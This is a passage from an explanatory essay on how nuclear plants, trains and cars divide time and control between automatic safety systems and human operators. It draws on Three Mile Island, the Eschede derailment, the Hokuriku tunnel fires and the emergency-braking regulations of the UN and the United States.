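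In *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996), NRC asked the public to comment on a new draft and on the committee's objections. The staff eventually dropped the idea of using the time limit to close B-17, arguing that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and safety studies of individual plants had dealt with the concern. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), and NRC closed the item that year with no new requirements.

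The committee's objection would apply equally to ONR's 30-minute figure if ONR presented it as a measurement. ONR avoids this by calling the figure a design principle, but the choice of 30 minutes is still a matter of judgement.

Without a fixed limit, the NRC has to judge individual cases. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reported that more owners were replacing automatic actions with manual ones or changing the time operators had to respond. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the owner changed the procedure for switching the cooling pumps to a new water source, allowing 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. The owner had not adequately shown that this was enough time if a valve failed to close automatically, because its simulator could not reproduce that failure. Its analysis also left out the time operators might lose through mistakes.

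ONR's rule would not necessarily have prevented this, because the switch comes when the storage tank runs low, which after a small break can be well beyond the first half hour. In that case, ONR would require proof that 11.3 minutes was enough, much as NRC did.

At Prairie Island, a plant in Minnesota, tests showed that the emergency water intake could not deliver the required flow. To give operators time to shut off cooling water to less important equipment, the owner assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action because the owner had changed the safety analysis without the necessary approval.

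In such reviews, the NRC considered the working conditions, the route to the equipment, training, instruments, and the time needed to recover from a mistake. It used the 1984 standard as guidance but accepted times from other analyses that took human performance into account. The standard allowed manual safety actions only where one mistaken manipulation would not push the plant past its design limits, so giving operators more time was not enough by itself.

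NRC's *Issue 24 Automatic ECCS Switchover Recirculation* notes that automatic switching reduces human error but slightly increases the risk of a spurious switch. Switching the pumps too early could leave them without enough water.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document time limits for manual actions, so it includes checking the limits as well as setting them at the design stage. The current edition dates from 2019, and the society reaffirmed it in 2024.

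### Operators may start a safety system but not defeat it

The UK principles treat starting a safety system differently from stopping one. If an operator notices a problem before the sensors do, the operator should be able to start the system early, as long as this does not interfere with its correct operation. If the system fails to start or performs badly, the operator may intervene to restore it or bring the plant to a safe state another way.

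During the 30 minutes, however, operators should not be able to disable or weaken a system that is working correctly while a protection signal still calls for it. ONR wants the design, not just the procedures, to prevent this. An owner may want operators to act early for commercial reasons, but must show that the operators' actions can't defeat a working safety system.

The difference reflects how serious each mistake is. Starting emergency cooling unnecessarily may interrupt production and put some stress on equipment. Stopping it while the reactor still needs cooling can destroy the core. An operator who has just heard twenty alarms could make either mistake, so the design should make the more serious one harder to commit.

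WENRA's version is less strict. The protection system must minimise the likelihood of operators defeating it in normal operation and in the more common disturbances. In the rarer accidents that the plant's safety systems must handle, it must not prevent operators from taking correct actions.

The principle depends on the word "correct". A control system can detect that a signal is present and a pump is running, but may not be able to determine whether running the pump is right in an unusual accident. Blocking every manual stop could force a harmful action to continue, but allowing a stop means relying on the operators' diagnosis.

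### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, because the light showed only the electrical command to the valve, not its position.

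About two minutes after the accident began, falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps. Less than three minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, since it would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure.

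The rising level misled them because steam forming elsewhere in the cooling system was pushing water into the pressuriser while the reactor lost water through the open valve. The operators did not close a second valve to stop the leak until more than two hours after the accident began. About half the core melted. A presidential commission later concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling running in the early stages.

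The pumps had started automatically. The operators then overrode this correct safety action within five minutes, when, by ONR's reasoning, the risk of error would be greatest. A design that followed the UK principle would have kept the pumps running while pressure was still low enough to require them. The pressuriser might have filled with water, but that would have been a much smaller problem than a melted core.

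The accident also shows the limit of a rule based only on time. After 30 minutes, the crew still believed the relief valve was closed, so they could have made the same mistake if the controls had simply unlocked then. ONR's condition that the protection signal must have ended is at least as important as the half hour, as is its requirement for a direct way to confirm that a safety system has operated correctly. At Three Mile Island, though, the misleading light was for the relief valve, not the injection pumps.

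In April 1979, the NRC instructed plants with similar reactors to use both time and a physical condition to decide when operators could stop the injection pumps. After low pressure had started the pumps, operators generally had to keep them running for at least 20 minutes and until the reactor's cooling water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit (28 degrees Celsius) below its boiling point. They could stop sooner only if the large low-pressure pumps had taken over and stayed stable for 20 minutes. The temperature condition would have revealed the misdiagnosis, because water close to boiling is a sign that the reactor is losing coolant or pressure.

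### A safety action that operators may hold back

Operators of boiling-water reactors are allowed to delay or block the *automatic depressurization system*. After a small leak, the pressure in the reactor can remain too high for the large low-pressure pumps to add water. If the high-pressure pumps can't keep up, the system opens relief valves that release steam into a pool. This lowers the pressure so that the low-pressure pumps can refill the reactor.

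In a typical design, very low water in the reactor and high pressure in the surrounding containment start a timer of about two minutes. The valves open when the timer runs out if a low-pressure pump is ready to supply water. Until then, operators can reset the timer to gain another two minutes or use an inhibit switch to keep the valves closed.

The delay gives the high-pressure pumps a chance to restore the water level, which would make the release unnecessary. A spurious release is worth avoiding because it rapidly cools the reactor and discharges much of its steam. ONR's *PMS Spurious Operation*, part of its assessment of the AP1000 pressurised-water reactor, similarly warned that accidentally opening that design's depressurization valves could itself start a serious event.

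The inhibit switch is mainly for a rarer emergency, in which the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. Operators may then be adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, to shut the reactor down. If the pressure fell, the low-pressure pumps could flood the core with cold water. Cold water strengthens the chain reaction in this type of reactor and would also dilute the boron. Under emergency procedures, operators therefore block the automatic release.

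The timer gives operators a veto window, and the protective release goes ahead if they do nothing. The window is far shorter than 30 minutes, but operators don't need a full diagnosis. They mainly have to see whether the water level is recovering, a limited decision like the crane driver's. Resetting the timer only postpones the release, so someone has to keep resetting it to hold the release off. The inhibit switch works more like a bypass, since it blocks the release until someone switches it back.

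The timer fits the UK principle fairly well, since the protection system does not signal the valves to open until the countdown ends. The inhibit switch fits less well. If the rods have failed, depressurization may be the wrong action, and ONR's principles allow operators to deal with circumstances that threaten safety. But the switch also works after an ordinary leak, when opening the valves may be the only way to get water to the core. An operator who misjudged the water level could then block a correct safety action, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

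A stricter design could enable the switch only when instruments show that the chain reaction is still producing power. Operators could then block the release in the emergency that justifies blocking it, but not after an ordinary leak. However, if the instruments wrongly showed that the reactor had shut down, operators could not stop cold water from reaching a core that was still running.

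## Trains that brake by themselves and passenger alarms that wait for the driver

Stopping makes a train safe in most emergencies, but trains need a long distance to stop. A computer therefore brakes the train if the driver is about to run past a red signal, whether or not the driver agrees. A tunnel or a bridge is a bad place to stop, so when a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, the driver gets a few seconds to keep the train moving.

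### Finding the last moment to brake

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common train protection system that EU countries are installing in place of their national ones. Its on-board computer predicts how the train's speed would fall if the emergency brake came on. Engineers call this prediction a *braking curve*. At a constant deceleration $a$, a train moving at speed $v$ needs a distance of

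$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

so doubling the speed makes the braking distance four times as long.

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the computer works backwards from the place where the train must stop to find the last point at which the emergency brake can still stop it in time. The computer uses the deceleration that the brakes can be relied on to produce, which is less than they normally produce, and adjusts for slopes. It then adds the distance the train covers before the brakes reach full force, and allows for errors in measuring speed.

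The driver gets several chances to act before that point:

1. At the *indication*, the display tells the driver to start braking.
2. The *permitted speed* then begins to fall. If the train goes faster than this, the display shows that it is overspeeding.
3. If the driver still doesn't slow down enough, a *warning* sounds.
4. On some trains, the computer next applies the *service brake*, the one drivers normally use. This avoids frequent emergency braking, which can damage the train and the track.
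5. At the last point, the computer applies the *emergency brake*.

On passenger trains, the system allows 9 seconds between the indication and the permitted-speed limit. On trains without the automatic service brake, it allows another 4 seconds before the emergency brake. The agency works out the distances for four trains, all running down a slope of 1 in 100:

| Train and speed | Indication to permitted-speed limit | Permitted-speed limit to emergency brake | Total distance from indication to stop |
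|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger, 300 km/h | 9 s, 750 m | 4 s, 333 m | 7,513 m |
| Conventional passenger, 160 km/h | 9 s, 400 m | 4 s, 178 m | 2,107 m |
| Fast freight, 160 km/h | 15.3 s, 680 m | 4 s, 178 m | 2,961 m |
| Slower freight, 100 km/h | 19.7 s, 547 m | 4 s, 111 m | 2,189 m |

The conventional passenger train travels 44.4 metres a second. It covers 578 m during the driver's 13 seconds and another 156 m in the 3.5 seconds that the brakes take to build up. If it then slowed at 1.3 metres per second squared, which is close to the brakes' normal performance, it would need about 760 m to stop. The remaining 613 m of the total allows for the slope, wet rails, differences between brakes and errors in the measured speed.

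Freight drivers get an earlier indication because freight trains' brakes take longer to build up. A freight train at 100 km/h therefore needs slightly more distance than a passenger train at 160 km/h.

The computer recalculates these limits several times a second. When the driver starts braking, the point at which the computer would intervene moves further ahead, and a driver who brakes enough never reaches it. Unlike a motorist who is prompted to take over from an automated car, the train driver is already driving and only has to brake harder.

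As with the overfilling tank, the computer can wait until shortly before the time budget runs out. But the wait reduces how many trains a line can carry, because each train needs clear track for the whole distance from the indication. At 300 km/h, one more second for the driver would add 83 m to that distance.

People also control the timing through data they choose in advance. The organisation that runs the track decides how certain it wants to be that the brakes will perform as assumed. In the conventional passenger example, the brakes would perform worse than assumed on dry rails in one emergency stop in 100 million. The train's operator supplies the braking data. If it gives only a general brake rating instead of detailed measurements, the same 160 km/h train needs 2,464 m, an extra 357 m. A rating that is too high would make the computer brake too late.

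The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) describes a calculator for a newer version of the ETCS specification. The calculator keeps the same warning and intervention limits and lets users enter stretches of slippery track.

### Positive train control in the United States

In 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required *positive train control* (PTC) on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic cargoes. Railways finished installing it on those lines at the end of 2020.

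The federal rule, 49 CFR 236.1005, requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones without permission, and trains running through a switch set the wrong way. It doesn't prescribe one braking formula for every railway. The system that most US freight railways use predicts the stopping distance, shows the driver a countdown and brakes the train if the driver doesn't slow it enough.

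Europe uses a common formula because each supplier wrote its own under an earlier version of ETCS. The same type of train could have different braking distances depending on who made its computer, so track engineers couldn't predict how much room it would need. The American approach lets railways adapt the calculation to very long freight trains, whose braking varies with their length and load. Their braking is also harder to predict, so a cautious calculation may stop a train well short of a signal that its driver could have obeyed.

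### Checking that the driver is still awake

A braking curve keeps a train only within the limits that the computer has in its data. It doesn't show whether the driver is conscious, and on lines without such a computer, a train may keep running after its driver collapses.

The oldest remedy is a *dead man's* control, a handle or pedal that the driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. It fails if an unconscious driver's body keeps it down. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack while driving a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The official inquiry found that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal in position. The train entered a bend far too fast and derailed, killing him and six passengers.

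A *vigilance device* requires the driver to do something from time to time, such as moving the throttle, sounding the horn or pressing a button. If the driver does nothing, the device gives a warning and then brakes the train. The US rule for freight locomotives, 49 CFR 229.140, sets the interval before the alarm according to speed:

$$t = \frac{2400}{\text{speed in miles per hour}}\ \text{seconds}$$

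The actual setting must be within 10 seconds of this figure. The formula gives 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and 80 seconds at 30. In both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile (about 1,070 m), so the formula in effect limits how far a train can go without any input from its driver. EU rules allow workshops to set the interval from 5 to 60 seconds.

A vigilance device gives the driver repeated veto windows during the journey and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond. Responding takes so little effort that a drowsy driver can learn to press the button out of habit, much as computer users approve security prompts without reading them. The device also can't detect whether the driver has noticed a red signal, and at 60 miles an hour a train could pass a signal 500 m away before the alarm sounded. Railways therefore need braking curves to guard against missed signals, as well as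 vigilance devices to stop the train when a driver no longer responds.

### Ten seconds to answer a passenger

A passenger who pulls an alarm may have seen a fire, a fight or someone caught in a door. The driver can't see which it is, and the passenger usually doesn't know what lies ahead on the line. The EU's specification for locomotives and passenger trains, in the April 2025 version published by EUR-Lex (2025), divides control between them according to where the train is:

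| Situation | What the alarm does | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing at a platform or leaving one | Brakes the train at once until it has stopped | Cancel the braking only after the train has stopped |
| Anywhere else | Applies at least the service brake after 10 seconds, give or take one second | Prevent the braking by acknowledging the alarm in time, or override it at any moment |
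| Alarm system isolated or faulty | Brakes the train at once | Override the braking |

BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system system requirements for mainline rail* states that the purpose of the middle rule is to let the driver keep going or stop at a safe location. The override in the last row comes from a guide by OTIF (2026), an intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport. OTIF explains that isolating the system should disconnect only the part that communicates with the driver, so passengers can still stop the train.

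At a platform, the most urgent danger is that a departing train drags someone whose coat or hand is caught in a door. If the train accelerated at 0.5 metres per second squared and the brakes came on only after 10 seconds, it would drag the person 25 m and reach 18 km/h before it began to slow down. Stopping there is also relatively safe, because at least part of the train is still beside the platform and people can get out.

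A passenger alarm applies the brake directly until the train has partly left the platform, which the train has to detect. OTIF accepts several methods, such as markers on the track, a set speed, a distance of about 100 m, or more than 10 seconds since the train started moving. These methods can give different results. A train that pulls away very slowly may still be beside most of the platform after 10 seconds, and an alarm would then give the driver time to cancel the stop even though someone might be caught in a door.

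Away from the platform, a train travels farther during a 10-second wait: 444 m at 160 km/h. But the wait lets a driver who knows that a tunnel ends in a kilometre carry on into the open air. If the driver has collapsed, nobody acknowledges the alarm and the train brakes. It might then stop in a tunnel, but a moving train with nobody in control is probably worse.

An acknowledgement shows only that the driver is aware of the alarm. The braking clause sets no deadline for what the driver does next, so the passenger's safety depends on the driver's judgement and the railway's operating rules. The driver can talk to the passenger over an intercom, and the train has to show the passenger that the driver has acknowledged the alarm, which OTIF says should happen within the same 10 seconds.

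Once the driver has acknowledged one alarm, the system automatically acknowledges any others until staff have reset them all. This stops passengers from overriding the driver's decision by pulling more handles, but an alarm about a second, unrelated emergency would not start a new countdown either.

### The broken wheel at Eschede

On 3 June 1998, a German high-speed train was travelling towards Hamburg at 200 km/h, according to DW's *Trial in High-Speed Rail Disaster Opens* (2002). The metal rim of a wheel on the first carriage broke. The train ran on for about 6 km before it derailed near the town of Eschede, and 101 people died, according to DW's *Germany recalls the Eschede train disaster* (2018).

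According to widely published accounts, a piece of the rim came up through the floor of the first carriage beside a passenger and his family. He went to find a member of staff instead of pulling the emergency brake. A conductor reportedly told him that company rules required staff to inspect the damage before stopping the train. The train derailed before the conductor could do so.

*ICE 1 crash at Eschede, 3rd June 1998*, an unofficial account, describes how the loose rim caught in a switch about 200 m before a road bridge and forced the first carriage off the rails. A second switch, 120 m further on, derailed more wheels. The third carriage then swung far enough sideways to destroy a pillar of the bridge, and the bridge fell on the carriages behind. Nothing on board had detected the broken rim, so the emergency brakes came on only when the train broke apart, which triggered them in both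 halves.

The train took about 108 seconds to cover the 6 km, which left a short time in which to stop it. If the emergency brake slowed it at 1 metre per second squared, it would need about 1,540 m to stop. To stop it before the first switch, someone would have had to pull the brake within about 77 seconds of the break. If the system waited 10 seconds for a driver who didn't answer, as it would today, and the gentler service brake then slowed the train at 0.7 metres per second squared, the limit would fall to about 55 seconds. These decelerations are assumptions, and the damaged wheel might still have derailed the train during braking, though at a lower speed.

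Walking through a train to find a conductor can take a minute, and walking back to inspect the damage takes more time. The inspection rule worked as a consent gate that kept the train running at full speed until the conductor approved a stop. Such a rule may be sensible for a strange noise, since a busy railway can't stop for every complaint. It makes little sense once a passenger has seen metal come through the floor, because an inspection could add little to what he had seen, and an unnecessary stop on open track would delay the train by only minutes.

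The current EU alarm might not have prevented the accident. The passenger would still have had to use it, and the driver could have acknowledged it and kept going while the conductor looked at the damage. To benefit from the 10 seconds, a railway also has to tell drivers to stop at the next safe place unless they have a good reason to continue.

German prosecutors charged three engineers with manslaughter over the wheel, so the trial was not about the decision to keep the train running. The court abandoned the trial in May 2003, after eight months. DW's *German Court Abandons Rail Crash Trial* (2003) reports that prosecutors and defence lawyers thought it would take too long to establish whether the men were guilty, and that public interest had waned. The court ordered each of them to pay €10,000, and lawyers for the victims and their relatives said they would challenge the decision in Germany's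 constitutional court.

### Two fires in the Hokuriku Tunnel

In Japan, a rule requiring train crews to stop at once had a terrible result. Japanese National Railways adopted it after a 1962 disaster at Mikawashima in Tokyo, when a commuter train ran into the wreckage of an earlier collision because nobody had stopped it in time. Stopping all traffic was a good way to prevent such follow-on collisions, but the rule also applied to burning trains, even in long tunnels.

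*The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire from Hokuriku-Tunnel* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) compares two fires in this tunnel, which is nearly 14 km long. In December 1969 the generator car of the sleeper train Nihonkai caught fire in the tunnel with about 500 people on board. The manual required the driver to stop immediately. He judged that stopping there would make it harder to fight the fire and get people out, so he drove on for about five minutes and stopped 300 m beyond the exit. Meanwhile the crew moved passengers away from the carriages nearest the fire. Firefighters put the fire out and nobody was hurt, but the railway punished the driver for breaking the rule.

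Three years later, at about 1:10 a.m. on 6 November 1972, passengers reported a fire in the dining car of the express train Kitaguni. The driver followed the manual and stopped at 1:13, a little over 5 km into the tunnel. The crew tried fire extinguishers and then began to uncouple the burning car. They eventually decided to drive the front part of the train out, but the power failed at 1:52 and the train could no longer move. Thirty people died and 714 were injured. All the deaths were from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*.

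Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in 5 to 10 minutes if it had kept going. This is plausible because the power stayed on for 39 minutes after the stop. But the comparison between the two fires is imperfect, since they started in different kinds of carriage and the 1972 train had roughly twice as far to go to reach the exit. A moving train can also fan a fire. Even so, 761 people would have been in the open air instead of a dark, smoke-filled tunnel.

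The crew's delay in evacuating people made things worse. Passengers behind the dining car waited about 50 minutes to be told to get out, and many of those in front of the car never got the instruction. A train on the other track picked up about 250 people who were trying to escape on foot and reversed out of the tunnel with them.

The earlier punishment probably influenced the crew in 1972, and Hisamune and Nakayama list it among the reasons they obeyed the manual. The railway could have treated the 1969 fire as a test of its rule, since a driver had broken it and everyone had survived. Instead, it changed the rule only after 30 people had died. It then told drivers to leave the tunnel first if the train could still run, and withdrew the punishment.

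The new rule doesn't help a train that has already stopped. In May 2011 a train in Hokkaido stopped in a tunnel with its engine on fire. The passengers left on their own initiative and all survived, but the transport ministry ordered the operator, JR Hokkaido, to improve because the crew had not guided them out properly. Mass Transit's *Sapporo*, a news report, explains that JR Hokkaido's manual, unlike those of other Japanese railway companies, required staff to confirm a fire by sight. That requirement could delay an evacuation when smoke hid the flames, as the inspection rule had delayed the stop at Eschede. The report adds that the companies' manuals prohibited stopping in tunnels or on bridges but gave no clear instructions for a train already stuck in a tunnel.

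### Who answers on a driverless metro

A driverless metro has nobody in the cab to acknowledge an alarm, so the European standard described in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* provides for a link between passengers and either a driver or an operations control centre. Staff at the centre can usually speak to passengers and see the carriage through cameras. There is no driver for a vigilance device to monitor, and the train protection system controls the train's speed and its distance from other trains throughout the journey.

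Metro trains are typically designed to continue to the next station if a passenger raises an alarm in a tunnel, and to wait there with their doors open. If stations are 1 km apart and the train averages 40 km/h, it arrives within 90 seconds. A train that is still leaving a platform stops at once, as on the main line. The train does not have to wait for the control centre to answer, which matters because one person there may be responsible for several trains, as with remote staff for driverless taxis.

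This arrangement works only while the train can move. If a fire cuts the power between stations, staff at the control centre have to start the tunnel fans, turn off any live rail beside the track, tell passengers which way to walk and stop other trains from entering the smoke. In the 2003 metro fire in Daegu, South Korea, poor communication between the control centre and the train drivers allowed a second train to pull in beside the burning one. According to research cited by Hisamune and Nakayama, the poor communication made the disaster worse.

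## Cars that warn, brake or hand control back to the driver

A train's computer can give the driver 13 seconds before it brakes because it has data on where the train must stop. A car's computer has only what its cameras and radar detect ahead, and an obstacle may move away before the car reaches it, so *automatic emergency braking* waits until the last second or two before a likely collision. Cars that drive themselves on motorways give the driver much longer to take over, because the driver may have been reading.

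### The last second before a collision

Engineers measure how close a collision is by the *time to collision*. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that reproduces the UN regulation on emergency braking, defines it as the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it:

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_\text{car} - v_\text{obstacle}}$$

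Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, towards a stationary car. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slow the car at 9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The last point at which braking can prevent the collision is

$$TTC_\text{last} = t_\text{brake} + \frac{v}{2a} = 0.3 + \frac{13.9}{2 \times 9} = 1.07 \text{ seconds}$$

The time budget ends at the last braking point, when the car is 15 metres from the obstacle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs the warning 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car is 36 metres away. If the warning comes only 0.8 seconds before the last braking point, the computer will already have braked for 0.7 seconds when the driver's foot reaches the pedal.

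### Why the car doesn't brake sooner

On a wet road the same car might slow at only 5 metres per second squared. It would then have to start braking at 1.7 seconds to avoid the collision. If it waited until 1.07 seconds, it would hit the stationary car at 33 km/h. Braking earlier would prevent this crash and others in which the brakes or tyres perform badly.

But at 1.7 seconds many drivers are about to brake or steer, and many obstacles are about to leave the lane. Suppose 1,000 approaches come within 1.7 seconds of a collision, and in 980 of them the driver reacts or the other car turns off before the gap falls to 1.07 seconds. A system that brakes at 1.7 seconds may prevent some extra crashes among the remaining 20, but it also brakes unnecessarily in the other 980. In the waiting model, the probability $p$ that the demand is real rises as the gap closes.

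Unnecessary braking can itself cause a crash. If two cars are travelling one second apart at 50 km/h and the first brakes fully for a shadow, the second will hit it at about 40 km/h if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

The conflict gets worse with speed. A driver who can move sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs about 0.9 seconds to shift the car by 2 metres, at any speed in this simple calculation. The time needed for braking increases with speed:

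| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Time when only steering still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at the last moment rarely interrupts a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle. At 100 km/h, it has to brake almost a second before it is too late to steer around the obstacle, so it will sometimes brake while the driver is calmly changing lanes.

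### What the UN and US rules require

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans, mainly for driving in towns. Many countries apply it, and the Australian draft would require it for new models from November 2027. The US counterpart is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, whose text as of August 2026 is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. Their main requirements differ considerably:

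| | UN Regulation 152 | US Standard 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a car ahead | At least 0.8 s before emergency braking, or when braking starts if the danger appears too late | Sound and a red symbol before braking, with no minimum interval |
| Speeds at which the car must brake for a car ahead | 10 to 60 km/h | 10 to 145 km/h |
| Speeds at which it must brake for pedestrians | 20 to 60 km/h | 10 to 73 km/h |
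| Test with a stationary car | No collision up to about 40 km/h; from 50 km/h, an impact at up to 25 km/h is acceptable | No contact from 10 to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Driver's override during braking | At any time, by a deliberate action such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard | No clause |
| Switching the system off | At least two deliberate actions; it comes back on at the next start | Generally no off switch, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing |

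The UN rule lets a car travelling at 50 km/h hit a stationary car at 25 km/h. With the brakes in the earlier example, the car could wait to brake until about 0.9 seconds before the collision, when steering is no longer much use. An impact at half the speed still has a quarter of the energy. The rule gives up that protection so that cars rarely brake when the driver has the situation under control.

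The US rule doesn't allow this compromise. The car must avoid all contact from 80 km/h without the driver's help, so it must start braking 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer clear. In the tests with driver braking, which run from 70 to 100 km/h, a device presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, but only hard enough to slow the car at about 0.4 g. At that rate the car would need 98 metres to stop from 100 km/h, instead of 43 metres at 9 metres per second squared. The system therefore has to strengthen the driver's braking, as well as brake by itself when the driver does nothing.

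The UN rule gives the driver 0.8 seconds to veto the braking, which is too short to help someone surprised by the warning. The override helps drivers who were already watching the obstacle and had planned to go around it. It can also do harm, because a frightened driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake makes the same movement as one who means to override. Standard 127 lets the manufacturer decide how to handle overrides, and its tests don't cover them because the test driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning.

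Both rules try to stop drivers from getting used to driving without the system. Under the UN regulation, false alarms and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch it off. In older versions of the regulation, switching off a car's stability control can also disable emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists a proposal to require two deliberate actions in that case too, which would make it harder for drivers to disable emergency braking by accident.

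### The disputed US deadline

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standard 127 in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. After carmakers asked it to reconsider, the agency made limited changes in November 2024 but kept that date, with an extra year for small manufacturers (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

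The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued in January 2025. According to Carrier Management (2025), it called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" and objected in particular to the requirement to avoid collisions at up to 100 km/h. The new Trump administration postponed the effective date of the November changes to 20 March 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that a court then paused the case while the government reviewed the standard, but the 2029 deadline stayed in place.

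On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers, but the rule is not yet final. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers.

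The alliance's president welcomed the proposal but wants the standard itself changed. He said the standard would make cars brake in an "unpredictable and erratic" way, according to a translated Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Carmakers have an interest in a weaker rule, but the steering calculation suggests their concern about high speeds has some basis. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

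New cars would still have automatic brakes under a later deadline. Under a voluntary commitment, twenty carmakers have now fitted them to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The dispute is therefore about how well the brakes must work.

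### How many crashes the brakes prevent

NHTSA projected in 2024 that its standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Researchers have also measured the effects of earlier systems on the road.

Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014. She compared cars that had optional crash-prevention systems with the same models without them, allowing for differences such as the driver's age. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often, and their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56% lower. Buyers who choose optional safety equipment may drive more carefully, which may explain some of the difference.

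The same study found that cars with both systems were hit from behind 20% more often. It didn't establish why, but sudden braking is a plausible explanation, since the driver behind gets no warning. The 50% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead still far outweighs this increase if the two kinds of crash are about equally common.

A 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, covered about 98 million vehicles. It found that automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, a modest improvement for six years of development. The reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles was only 9%.

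Darkness is a large part of the problem for pedestrians. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that systems with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. Standard 127 addresses this weakness, even if carmakers need longer to meet it, because it requires tests in near darkness with a mannequin that stands in the road, crosses it or walks along it.

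### Braking for nothing

In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in the United States because of a software update for its driver-assistance system. The update could interrupt communication between two chips when a car woke from standby. The cars then misjudged the speed of other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings or emergency braking. Drivers began complaining within hours. Tesla disabled the affected functions, sent out corrected software within about two days, and reported no crashes or injuries.

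That fault was easy to find because it appeared suddenly in many cars, but rare false braking that depends on the road is harder to investigate. NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the investigation was still open more than three years later. Truck drivers who commented on a proposed braking rule blamed guardrails on bends and shadows under bridges for false alarms.

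Neither situation appears in the US test for cars. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In both cases the system must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. That limit seems reasonable, because if a car braked that hard at 50 km/h, a driver following one second behind would get less than 3 metres closer before reacting. But the test has only two scenarios, and the system will encounter many kinds of bridge, bend and sign, so a car could pass both and still brake for shadows.

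### Ten seconds to take over

On some motorways a driver may legally do something else, such as watch a film on the car's screen, while the car drives itself. UN Regulation 157 covers the systems that allow this, called *automated lane keeping systems*. It limited them to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, and amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

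The system can't handle every situation, so the driver must stay able to take over. When the car approaches the end of the motorway, for example, it issues a *transition demand*, better known as a takeover request. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car alerts the driver and keeps driving.
2. After no more than 4 seconds without a response, the alert becomes more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car may begin a *minimal-risk manoeuvre* no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. This is its own fallback stop. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

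At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it stops. It must make the request early enough to stop before reaching any event it can predict, so at this speed the request must come at least 524 metres before the motorway ends. At 60 km/h, 201 metres would be enough.

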